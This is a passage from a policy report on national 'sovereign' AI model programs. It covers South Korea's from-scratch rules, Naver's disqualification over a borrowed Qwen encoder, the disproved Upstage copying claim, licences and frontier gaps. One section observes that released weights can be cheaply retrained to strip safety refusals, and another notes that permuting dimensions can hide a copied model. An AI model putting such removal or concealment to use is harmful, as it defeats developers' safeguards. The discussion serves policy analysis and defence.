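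Moving from adapting models to building them is harder, but the obstacle varies by country. Singapore has enough money. Its S$70 million program is nearly twice the $28 million chip bill for Sarvam's first models, though it has to cover more than chips. In 2024 the government set aside another S$500 million for high-performance computing, and The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* describes further funding up to 2030. Staff numbers are not an obvious obstacle either. The SEA-LION v4.5 model card credits 41 people, and South Korea's Motif pre-trained a much larger model with fewer than 30. AI Singapore would need people with recent experience of big training runs, but it could probably start building its own models within a few years if the government wanted it to. For now, adapting existing models gives it better results for less money than building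 its own would.

Taiwan's supercomputing centre is building new machines, so chips may become less of a constraint. The task force would still have to commit the chips to a long training run and find people who have managed such a run before.

Latin America has enough data to train models but is short of the other resources it needs. CENIA plans to train later versions on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá that cost $4.5 million, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. That sum would buy about 15 of Nvidia's newest-generation GPUs at the price per GPU that South Korea has budgeted. It would buy a larger number of older chips, but still too few to compete with Cohere, let alone with American or Chinese developers.

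States can also fall in standing. Canada's position depends mostly on one company, and Chatham House notes that middle powers often train good researchers and then lose them. Britain lost DeepMind to Google in 2014. The Canadian government's stake in Cohere is partly an attempt to prevent a similar loss.

Programs that adapt existing models add little to the first premise of the argument about control, because a US–China agreement to stop publishing stronger weights would cut off most of their supply of new base models. They would then need builders elsewhere. Cohere's licence already lets anyone adapt Command A+, so one capable builder outside such an agreement could supply many countries that cannot pre-train a model themselves.

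## What makes a model a country's own

Countries that pre-train their own models still use something from abroad, and the term "sovereign" doesn't specify how much is allowed. It can mean that a domestic organisation owns the developer, that the developer trained the weights from scratch, that the design and data are domestic, that the chips are located in the country, or that the country could continue its work if foreign supplies stopped.

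Most definitions of sovereign AI combine several criteria. *Why Naver, Nvidia are teaming up for 'sovereign AI'* (Jie, 2024) defines it as a nation's ability to develop models with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business network. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X* describes it as infrastructure and a model that a country or company fully owns and controls. Kan and colleagues think a country can rule out a foreign cut-off only if it pre-trains its own model and runs it on its own GPUs.

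A model can pass one test and fail another. Sarvam is an Indian company, but its earlier Sarvam-M started from French weights. Naver Cloud offers factories AI from France's Mistral on its own Korean platform, so that they don't have to export their data (Mistral AI's *NAVER Cloud*). Canada's Cohere, by contrast, trains its own models but relies on an American company to operate its Ontario data centre.

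Home-grown design is rarer than home-grown weights. Money Today credits South Korea's Motif with its own architecture, tokenizer, optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and kernel (low-level code for the chips). Few other builders could claim the same. Home-grown training data is even harder to come by. Upstage trained its Solar Open 2 on about 12 trillion tokens, according to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B*. The Korean government wants to buy a trillion tokens for its frontier program, about a twelfth of that amount.

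Training from scratch matters most for the argument about control, because a developer that has done it once can probably do it again, as long as it has chips.

### Naver's borrowed encoders

South Korea had to turn these ideas into a rule because its competition was open only to "independent" models. The ministry's guidance defined these as domestic models whose builders carry out everything from design to pre-training, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. This excluded fine-tuned foreign models, regardless of their quality.

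Naver Cloud unveiled its two entries on 29 December 2025. One, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, combined a language model with separate encoders for images and sound. These encoders are neural networks that convert pictures or recordings into lists of numbers, which the language model can process alongside text. In early January, people who compared the published weights found that Naver's vision encoder nearly matched one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Newsspace (2026) reported a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a correlation of 98.98%.

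Naver admitted it had used the Chinese encoder and defended this as good engineering. In The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, the company compared a vision encoder to an optic nerve, which passes signals to the brain. It argued that a builder should develop its own generative model but need not retrain a standard component. It also said it had its own vision technology, VUClip, and could switch to its own encoder later.

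On 15 January the ministry disqualified Naver, whose combined score had put it among the top four of the five teams (AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026)). Vice Minister Ryu cited Naver's technical report, which stated that the video and audio encoders used an existing open model's weights unchanged. He said there was no licensing problem, but that Naver should have cleared the weights and trained the encoders on its own data. According to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he wanted teams to do the training themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience".

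Accounts differ on whether Naver had changed the encoder. The ministry said that the weights were frozen, meaning that Naver's training never updated them. But Newsspace reports that Naver described the encoder as fine-tuned, and its correlation with the original was 98.98%, while an exact copy should have a correlation of 100%. Naver may have trained it a little, or the comparison may have used a slightly different release, since reports name both Qwen 2.4 and Qwen 2.5. The encoder would have broken the rules either way, because they also barred fine-tuned foreign weights.

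Whether Naver had fair warning is less clear. Kan and colleagues say the government did not spell out what could be taken from open-source projects until after teams had submitted their models. The ministry replied that its guidelines contained relevant examples, that it had held information sessions, and that Naver never asked about encoders. Naver did explain that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but the ministry refused to consider this because the evaluation had already started (The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026)). Naver should probably have asked, but the ministry promised more specific standards for the next round, which suggests that the first set left room for honest mistakes.

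Naver neither appealed nor applied for the vacant place. One startup official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the program had come to look like "a contest of mutual accusations" (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026).

In June 2026 Naver announced its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, and a small model built on it for military use (Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026)). In September the ministry chose a Naver-led consortium of 32 companies and institutions over one led by SK Telecom to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the group will get up to 256 Nvidia chips from the state. Alibaba's encoder was therefore a shortcut that Naver could do without, and Naver's disqualification is poor evidence that it depended on Alibaba.

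### Where the ministry drew the line

The rule that came out of the dispute lets a team borrow a design but not the weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes three sides to the ministry's assessment:

- Technically, the team must train the whole model from scratch, though it may use open-source tools.
- As a matter of policy, no outside licence may limit the country's control of the model.
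- Ethically, the team must be open about its sources and follow their licences.

Naver failed only the technical test. Evaluators also criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work, but considered this ethical shortcoming too minor for disqualification.

Requiring an original architecture would have left the ministry with few candidates. In The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*, an industry representative said that all five first-round teams seemed to have started from Chinese designs, some with little modification. Even LG, which won the round, had mostly optimised and recombined existing ideas. On 27 January a senior ministry official confirmed that teams could use open models as references if they proved they could do their own pre-training.

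The ministry also promised more points to teams that did more of the training themselves, but it was slow to work out the details. Teams had already begun second-round development when Digital Today reported that they still did not know exactly what was allowed, or whether using technology from their own partners might break the rules. By June the ministry had consulted the industry on the criteria, and no team was disqualified on these grounds in the second round.

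Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thinks the ministry chose the wrong test. He argues that the test should be whether a country has the rights and the ability to modify a model and operate it independently, and that a country with both has no reason to insist on training from scratch. Naver's model would pass his test, and Singapore's SEA-LION probably would too. His test suits a government that mainly wants to keep today's services running, but passing it shows little about whether the country could produce a better model next year. Copying weights also doesn't give companies the experience of designing and training models that Ryu said the project existed to provide.

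### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, two weeks before Naver's disqualification, Upstage faced a more serious charge. Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived all of its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu. He wrote that it was "highly regrettable" to see a suspected copy in a taxpayer-funded project (The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*).

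The suspicion had some basis, since Upstage had built its December 2023 model, Solar 10.7B, on a Mistral model, as European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* records. But Ko's evidence was limited to the two models' normalisation weights, which he found were 96.8% similar in some sections.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, answered the next day in front of about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. He showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). According to Digital Today, he also argued that normalisation weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model and tend to look alike in any two language models. The tokenizers also differed. Solar Open's vocabulary had 196,000 entries and shared only about 80,000 of them, or 41%, with the other model, while he said tokenizers from the same family usually share more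 than 70%. (The overlap is 53% of the other model's 150,000 entries, which is still below 70%.) Upstage did correct the wording of a licence notice, because it had reused some public code for running the model.

Ko apologised on 3 January. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he said he had gone public before checking his findings further because the matter was of national interest. The ministry later cleared Upstage's weights too.

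### Why a similarity of 99% can mean nothing

A normalisation layer keeps the signals inside a network from growing or shrinking too much. It multiplies each signal by a learned number, and developers usually start all these numbers at 1. After training they have moved, but they are still mostly positive and often bunched together. This makes them a bad choice for Ko's measure, cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

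$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}$$

Suppose that two developers who have never met each end up with a long list of weights, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lists are independent, so the product of two paired entries averages 1 × 1 = 1. The square of an entry averages 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The cosine similarity is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{1+0.01}\approx 0.99$$

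even though neither developer copied anything. A short example gives the same result. Take a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99, but knowing whether an entry of a is high or low tells you nothing about the matching entry of b.

Subtracting each list's mean before comparing the lists fixes this problem and gives the Pearson correlation. The lists in the example become (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and their correlation is zero. Each normalisation layer in Solar Open and GLM has 4,096 weights. For independent lists of that length, chance typically produces correlations of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016.

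Ko's company, Sionic AI, later redid its analysis this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It also added two models for comparison: INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, which Microsoft developed independently. The table gives the results for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
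|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Solar Open is no closer to GLM than Phi is, and the one derived model is easy to identify. Sionic also compared every Solar Open layer with every GLM layer, in case Upstage had copied layers into different positions. In a copy, matching layers would have a clearly higher correlation than the rest, but layers in the same position averaged 0.013 and the others averaged 0.011.

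By contrast, the correlation for Naver's encoder was still about 0.99 on the same measure. Newsspace's figures therefore support the conclusion that the encoder's weights came from Qwen, which Naver did not deny.

### Better tests

Sionic concedes that normalisation weights alone can neither prove nor rule out that one model was derived from another. They are a tiny fraction of the model, and a copyist could hide the match by shuffling the order of the network's internal dimensions consistently across every layer, which removes the correlation without changing the model's behaviour.

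Sionic recommends two methods designed for this problem. HuRef relies on the directions of a model's parameter vectors, which stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. REEF feeds the same inputs to two models and compares their internal responses. Shuffling the dimensions does not defeat REEF, because its similarity measure ignores their order.

Training records can provide stronger evidence than the finished weights. The main record is the loss log, which tracks how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with random weights spreads its guesses almost evenly over the vocabulary, so with 196,000 entries its loss should start near

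$$\ln(196{,}000)\approx 12.2$$

A model already trained on language starts with a much lower loss. Borrowed weights with a new tokenizer would also show a high loss at first, but it would then drop suspiciously fast. Developers can also fake a log, so checkpoints are useful as further evidence. If Upstage had started from GLM, its earliest checkpoints would resemble GLM most closely. Examiners can also resume training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

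In the first round, the Korean ministry's ten outside experts reviewed training logs as well as technical reports. This kind of inspection needs the developer's cooperation, which a government can demand from companies that use its chips. A foreign government or an outside researcher usually has only the published weights.

### Sarvam-M and Rakuten

Sarvam named Mistral Small as the base for Sarvam-M when it released the model in 2025, so no one had to investigate the model's origin. India's program can approve such adaptations, but South Korea's rule excludes them. Sarvam later trained its own models from scratch, as Upstage did after adapting Mistral's weights, so Sarvam-M was a poor guide to what Sarvam could do.

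The status of Rakuten AI 3.0, from the Japanese e-commerce group, is less certain. It is reportedly built on a DeepSeek model. If Rakuten started with DeepSeek's weights, its model is an adaptation, however much Japanese text the company added. A shared architecture would not prove this, because many developers copy DeepSeek's published design and train their own weights. Comparing DeepSeek's weights with Rakuten's, or with Rakuten's early checkpoints if the company released them, would settle the question.

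### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation is a harder case for any from-scratch rule. A developer can start with random weights and do all the training on its own machines, but still use text that a foreign model generated. Much of what the new model learned would then come from the foreign one, even though the loss log would look normal and the two models' weights would not match.

The three criteria that Digital Today lists for the first Korean round exclude fine-tuned foreign models and frozen encoder weights, and require independent development from design to pre-training. They include no rule on training on a foreign model's outputs. Ryu's objection to free-riding seems to apply to this too, although a developer that distils a model does learn how to run the training. A total ban on this would be very hard to enforce, because synthetic data is now a normal part of training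 data and the web contains so much chatbot text that a developer can pick some up by accident. So a model that sounds like ChatGPT, or even claims to be ChatGPT, was not necessarily distilled from it on purpose.

A more practical question would be how much of the training data came from other models, which ones, and at what stage. A few thousand synthetic mathematics problems late in training create little dependence. SEA-LION v4.5, which its developers distilled from a larger Qwen model, depends far more on its teacher. A teacher with open weights can keep producing examples after its developer stops releasing new models, but it won't improve. A builder that relies on a closed teacher could suddenly lose access to it.

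### The chips underneath

Every large national program depends on American-designed chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's. India's ZenteiQ used Google's instead. Putting the hardware in a domestic data centre protects a country's data and makes it harder for a foreign cloud company to cut off service, but it doesn't help the country replace the chips.

South Korea shows how hard this is to fix. It makes some of the world's best memory chips and has two designers of AI processors, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, but Kan and colleagues judge both to be well behind Nvidia in scale, software and availability. They think South Korea can raise the money for data centres fairly easily but cannot buy guaranteed access to the latest chips. Upstage can run its model, Solar Open 2, on FuriosaAI's processors, which might keep services going if foreign chip supplies were cut off, but it trained the model on Nvidia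 B200s.

The dependence also goes beyond hardware. SK Telecom works with Nvidia on training data and software frameworks for its A.X models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*. Korean companies are also committing to more Nvidia hardware. Kan and colleagues report that SK Group plans to install 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems and Naver another 200 megawatts. South Korea has some leverage because SK Hynix is one of Nvidia's most important memory suppliers. But the American government controls exports, and it may not prioritize Nvidia's supply chain.

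An export ban on chips would take time to have an effect. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 took 2 million GPU-hours to train. The 768 B200s that the Korean government provided in the first half of 2026 could supply that many in about three and a half months. Chips already in the country would keep working, so developers could go on training models of roughly the current size for years. They would struggle to train much larger ones while competitors moved to newer chips.

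## How open the releases are, and whether they will stay open

A shortage of chips could slow a builder's next model, but it wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. How far a model can spread depends on what its builder publishes. There are four main degrees of openness:

- Access through a service: users send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. LG opened K-EXAONE 2.5 to the public this way in November 2026.
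- Weights under a restrictive licence: anyone can download the model, but the licence limits what they may do with it, for instance by banning commercial use.
- Weights under a permissive licence: users can do almost anything with the model if they keep the legal notices.
- A fully open release: the developer also publishes the training data and code.

The move from offering a model as a service to releasing its weights for download matters most for controlling dangerous models, whatever the licence permits. Licences matter more to companies, because a developer can sue them for breaking the terms.

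### What the licences allow

| Model | Published | Licence | Main conditions | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | January 2026 | LG's own | Apparently some limits on commercial use | Weights, technical report |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 31 July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, mark changed files | Weights, technical report |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, mark changed files | Weights, technical report |
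| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | July 2026 | Upstage's own | Naming and credit rules for derived models | Weights, technical report |
| Motif 3 (Motif) | July 2026 | MIT | Keep notices | Weights from before and after post-training, technical report |
| Sarvam 105B (Sarvam) | Early 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, mark changed files | Weights, launch post |

The Apache and MIT licences let anyone sell products based on a model, modify it or use it to build a competitor. SK Telecom's *A.X K2* is available for both research and commercial use, and people can download the weights of Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* without requesting access.

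Upstage's licence is more demanding. Under the terms in Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, anyone who uses the model to create, train, fine-tune, distil or improve another model must start the new model's name with "Solar". They must also display "Built with Solar" in public material and include a copy of the licence. Because the naming rule covers distillation, a rival that trained on Solar's answers would have to put Upstage's brand in its own product's name. Most rivals would probably train on another model's answers instead.

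SK Telecom, by contrast, wants others to learn from its models. According to Computer Weekly, it saw A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2, as a teacher for smaller models and as "digital social overhead capital", or public infrastructure. It released A.X K1 under the Apache license too.

LG has changed its terms more than the others. In 2024 it acknowledged that it might lose some technical and business advantages by publishing EXAONE 3.0, and Maginative's *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0* criticised the model's restrictive licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2* classifies the licence for EXAONE 4.0 as non-commercial. LG then wrote another licence for its first entry in the Korean competition, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-236B-A23B*. When it switched to Apache in July 2026, LG AI Research said the aim was "openness and adoption" and that the new licence allowed unrestricted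 commercial use, which implies that the previous licence restricted it.

Motif loosened its terms between two versions of the same model. The beta's licence banned commercial use without written permission, according to Interfaze's *motif 3 beta*.

Some developers add rules about misuse. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* prohibits malicious activities that violate LG's ethical principles, and SK Telecom asks users to refrain from producing targeted disinformation. These rules may have little legal force. *Beyond the Binary* points out that licences such as Apache and MIT mainly cover copyright and redistribution and don't restrict particular uses. Naver's licence for its HyperCLOVA X SEED models is stricter and requires anyone who redistributes a model to include Naver's list of prohibited uses in their own agreements as an enforceable term, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB.

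Even strict terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese developers allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

None of the models in the table is fully open. SK Telecom gives the clearest explanation. It pre-trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens, and much of the English text and code came from public collections that outsiders could also use. But it keeps its crawl of the Korean web, about 1.37 trillion tokens, private, and its contracts with data suppliers allow it to publish the model but not the data. Outsiders would therefore find the Korean material hardest to reproduce, and that material is much of the reason for having a Korean model. If the ministry bought data for the teams on similar terms, its support makes a fully open release harder.

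Japanese developers differ more widely, from Preferred Networks, which sells PLaMo 3.0 Prime, to LLM-jp, which publishes its work for others to study.

### What governments require

Accounts conflict on whether the Korean competition requires openness. The Asia Business Daily's report on the August 2025 selection suggests that openness earned points but was not a condition of entry. A year later, Kan and colleagues wrote that the competition requires teams to open-source all their technical components.

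All four teams published their weights in July 2026, which suggests that they were required to, or at least under strong pressure to. But the ministry can't have insisted on a standard open-source licence, since LG won the first round and Upstage came second in the next, each with a custom licence. It can't have required teams to release all their training data either, because SK Telecom withheld some and finished first. LG and Motif may have loosened their terms partly to impress the experts, whose marks covered wider impact.

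In India, developers seem to have decided how open their models are. IndiaAI's published terms protect the government's right to use the models, which does not require letting anyone else download them. Sarvam did not promise to publish its models until it faced public criticism, but it then went further than it had to by choosing the Apache license for its 105B model. The published terms would not stop it from keeping its planned trillion-parameter model closed.

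Japan's Noetra has made the vaguest promise. In the joint statement from Honda and the other core members, Noetra says it will make its models available externally and release them "in stages", depending on the progress of its research and on practical use. The statement does not mention weights or a licence. "In stages" could mean that Noetra publishes each version when it is ready, gives partners early access, or offers a service first and weights later.

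METI's goal of giving Japanese developers the weights of at least one model a year suggests that partners will get access first. If only approved Japanese companies can get the weights, Noetra's models will not be open-weight. NEDO plans to hold the rights, so the state will probably make the final decision.

### Why nobody can take weights back

Weights are ordinary files, so a developer has no technical way to delete or disable other people's copies. People can also change the files and publish their own versions. For example, the Hugging Face user 0ppxnhximxr published *Motif-3 FP8*, an unofficial compressed version of Motif 3, after doing the same with the beta. Both compressed versions would still be available if Motif deleted its own files. A developer can put a stricter licence on its next model, but people can keep using the old one under the old terms.

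A single saved copy is enough to keep a national model in circulation, even if few people download it. Hugging Face counted 3,334 downloads of K-EXAONE 2.0 in one month and 362 of Solar Open 2.

A model's large size also need not keep people from running it. SK Telecom recommends at least 800 gigabytes of GPU memory for A.X K2, which is far more than a home computer has, but a server with eight Nvidia B200s would be enough. Renting one would cost about $55 an hour at the rate the Korean ministry estimated for its own program.

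Safety training is also unreliable after a release, because anyone who can retrain the weights can weaken the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* describes the cost and effort of doing this as minimal. That is plausible, because the retraining only has to change which requests the model answers, not teach it anything about the dangerous subject.

A company that runs its model as a service can also filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but these protections don't carry over when someone downloads the weights. Users can also damage a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. LG's high safety scores for K-EXAONE 2.0 as published therefore give little assurance about versions that other people make from it.

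Motif Technologies has published *Motif 3 Base*, the model's weights as they were after pre-training. This version has had no safety training, and the company warns users not to expect refusals. Base models are useful to researchers and companies that want to do their own post-training. People could already retrain the finished model to remove its safety training, so the base version probably adds only a little risk, by saving them some work.

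Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance, aims to build in defences that survive further training. Deep-Lock encrypts the parameters so that only someone with a key can modify the model. With machine unlearning, a developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. *Beyond the Binary* treats all three as promising but immature, and cites doubts about whether unlearned knowledge stays gone if someone tries to train it back in. If unlearning can be made to work, it seems the most useful of the three for an open release, because it would leave less for an attacker to recover.

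### Will the builders keep publishing?

Licences in the Korean competition became more permissive between 2025 and 2026, but Kan and colleagues see the opposite trend in open models generally. They cite the Chinese company Moonshot, which requires any business making more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering Kimi K3.

Both trends make commercial sense. A developer with few users gains attention by giving its model away, but once the model is popular, the developer loses sales to hosting companies that can offer it without having paid to train it. If a Korean model became as popular as Kimi, its developer would have similar reasons to tighten the terms.

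A restriction like Moonshot's would affect cloud companies but do nothing to control dangerous uses, because people could still download the model. For the argument about control, a builder counts as closed only once it stops publishing new weights.

National builders have good reasons to keep their releases open. They still hope for wider use at home and influence abroad, and a state that wants such influence has to compete with Chinese models that are free to download. Taxpayers can also reasonably expect something in return for their money. Kan and colleagues explain that Nvidia supports open models because, if AI development concentrates in a few large companies, it will have only a few large customers, most of which are trying to design their own chips.

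Cost also helps explain why builders have released their models so openly. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The public budget for Korea's frontier program is about $3.5 billion, though the two figures don't cover the same things. A company can give away a $15 million model for publicity much more easily than one that cost billions.

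Revenue will matter more in the frontier program because the state and private investors will own shares in the developer. A developer can make money from an open model, for instance by selling support or custom versions, but it usually earns more when customers have to pay for access. The government could vote for openness even if that reduced its returns, but the private investors would have little reason to agree.

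Security is another reason to close the strongest models. Bae wants the frontier model to deal with cybersecurity threats, and a model that is good at finding software weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders. President Lee has called the frontier model a national strategic asset, which is hard to reconcile with letting any foreign government download it.

The ministry does not appear to have announced release terms for the frontier program. Ryu hoped the Korean model would get close to the leading Chinese open models in performance, but he didn't promise to publish it. The call for applications, due in December 2026, would be the natural place to set the terms. If the ministry waits until the developer has trained the model, investors will have much more to lose from a release and will presumably fight harder against it.

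Most likely, companies will publish smaller models for industry while the frontier developer sells access to its best one. *Beyond the Binary* suggested in 2025 that the United States might adopt a similar policy, encouraging open release up to some level of capability and protecting the strongest models as national security assets. It also said the Chinese government might restrict its companies' releases. If both happened, a Korean or Indian builder could gain many users by staying open, which might outweigh the reasons to close.

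This makes the argument about control harder to defend, because the commercial and security reasons to keep a model closed get stronger as it approaches the frontier. The Korean and Indian builders clearly cannot take back the current models they have published. Whether they would also release a much more capable model is a guess, and a government that pays for the training can still influence that decision.

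### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers earn the right to release a model more openly by showing that it is safe enough. Most models could stay open, including many that are already available. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it. The proposal compares this to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive genetic and medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

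Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from experts in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Formal international standards would be better in principle but, according to the proposal, too slow for AI. It suggests copying the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews whether new chemistry affects the Chemical Weapons Convention. The institutes could also work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, so they can use secret information in their tests and publish general guidance based on it.

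One company's caution achieves little if another can publish a similar model without the same checks, a problem that a common standard would solve. In 2025, for example, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk.

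The proposal lists some of its own weaknesses. Developers would have to pay for vetting, monitoring and secure infrastructure. The safety institutes have different priorities, with Britain's focused on frontier risks and Singapore's more on applications. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without access.

Some supporters of open models argue that graded definitions of openness compromise the idea itself, and some developers believe that public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing does. In a manifesto that Kan and colleagues quote, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. The scrutiny argument is the strongest of these for models of moderate risk, because developers can use what outsiders find to fix the next version. It is weaker for a model that could help someone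 build a weapon, because the problem may be discovered too late.

For a middle power, the biggest objection is probably political. If American or British institutes decided who could download the best models, governments that started these programs to avoid a foreign cut-off would face that risk again. They would be more likely to accept a system in which their own institutes helped set the thresholds and did some of the testing.

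Vetted downloads can also leak, and the comparison with medical databases understates that risk. A leaked health record harms the people it describes, but a leaked model could give its capabilities to anyone in the world. A sandbox avoids this risk by keeping the weights on the developer's servers. METI's plan to give Noetra's weights to Japanese developers would carry it. If hundreds of manufacturers and robotics startups received copies, poor security at any one of them could expose the weights.

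## How close these models are to the frontier

Weights that nobody can take back are a problem for international control only if the model can do something dangerous. The usual stand-in for danger is closeness to the frontier, which people measure in four ways:

- Share of the top score: a model's score on a test divided by the best score any model has on the same test.
- Lag in months: the time from when any model first reached a given score to when the national model did.
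- Training compute: the number of operations that went into the model, set against other models or a legal threshold.
- Dangerous capabilities: results on tests of particular harmful skills, such as breaking into networks or working with pathogens.

How close Motif 3, the top-scoring Korean model of summer 2026, is to the frontier depends heavily on the measure. It had three-quarters of the top score on the Artificial Analysis index and trailed the leaders by perhaps eight months. But its pre-training used only about a hundredth of the compute threshold for a "frontier" model under California law, and its model card has no results on dangerous capabilities.

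### Share of the top score

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index, so a score means little without the version. Motif's earlier 12.7B model scored 45 in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*, and Motif 3 scored 47 eight months later. The two-point difference understates Motif's progress, because the top score in December was 73 and Artificial Analysis then replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered with less familiar ones, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The changing tests also affected Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 in August, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, but only 20 in November on version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis's *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교* (2026).

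The August scores of the Korean models come from version 4.1.1, according to Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*. The top score at the time was 63, for a model from Anthropic. (The source for this, Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026), calls the model Claude Opus 4.6, but the article is a machine translation and may have the name wrong.)

| Model | Index score, August 2026 | Share of top score |
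|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | 42 | 67% |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 31 | 49% |

Solar Pro 4 was not Upstage's entry in the competition. Motif 3 ranked tenth among all language models and fourth among open-weight ones.

The gap is larger than three-quarters suggests. Motif was 16 points behind the leader on this index, and Kan and colleagues observe that a gap of ten or more points has almost always meant a step change in ability, like the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1. They were comparing Motif with Upstage, not with the leader.

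A share also depends on how hard the test is. Sarvam 105B scored 90.6 on MMLU, an old general-knowledge test, slightly above the 90.0 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Nearly every good model now scores about that much, so the test can't separate them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, Sarvam AI reports 11.2 for Sarvam 105B, while Motif Technologies reports 37.0 for Motif 3. Motif 3 also leads on two other tests that both companies report, by 83.4 to 78.7 on graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and by 76.2 to 45.0 on fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified). Each company reported its own scores, so the five-point gap in science may mean nothing, but the 31-point gap in software almost certainly reflects a real difference. Motif also had several more months to work on its model.

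Sarvam's launch post doesn't include a score on the Artificial Analysis index. Japan's position is even harder to judge because Fujitsu has published only an average score for Kozuchi PHOTON, which doesn't show what share of any top score the model reaches.

### Months behind

Lag has the advantage that a month is the same length on every test. For a model *M* with score *s*,

$$\text{lag} = t_M - t_{\text{first}}(s)$$

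where $t_M$ is the model's release date and $t_{\text{first}}(s)$ is the date when any model first scored at least *s* on the same version of the test.

That condition is hard to meet for Motif 3. Early in 2026, the leaders on version 4.0 of the index were GPT-5.2 with 51, Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, all released in November or December 2025. If a score of 47 meant the same on both versions, Motif 3 would have been about eight months behind when it appeared in July 2026. It probably doesn't mean the same, so this is only a rough estimate.

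On tests that have not changed, the lag differs by skill. In software, Motif 3 scored 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 66.6 that Sarvam lists for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the best coding models of May 2025, so Motif was probably less than 14 months behind on that test. It seems to have been further behind in science. It scored 83.4 on GPQA Diamond, barely above the 82.8 that Sarvam lists for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from the first half of 2025, and Google's best model at the time presumably scored higher.

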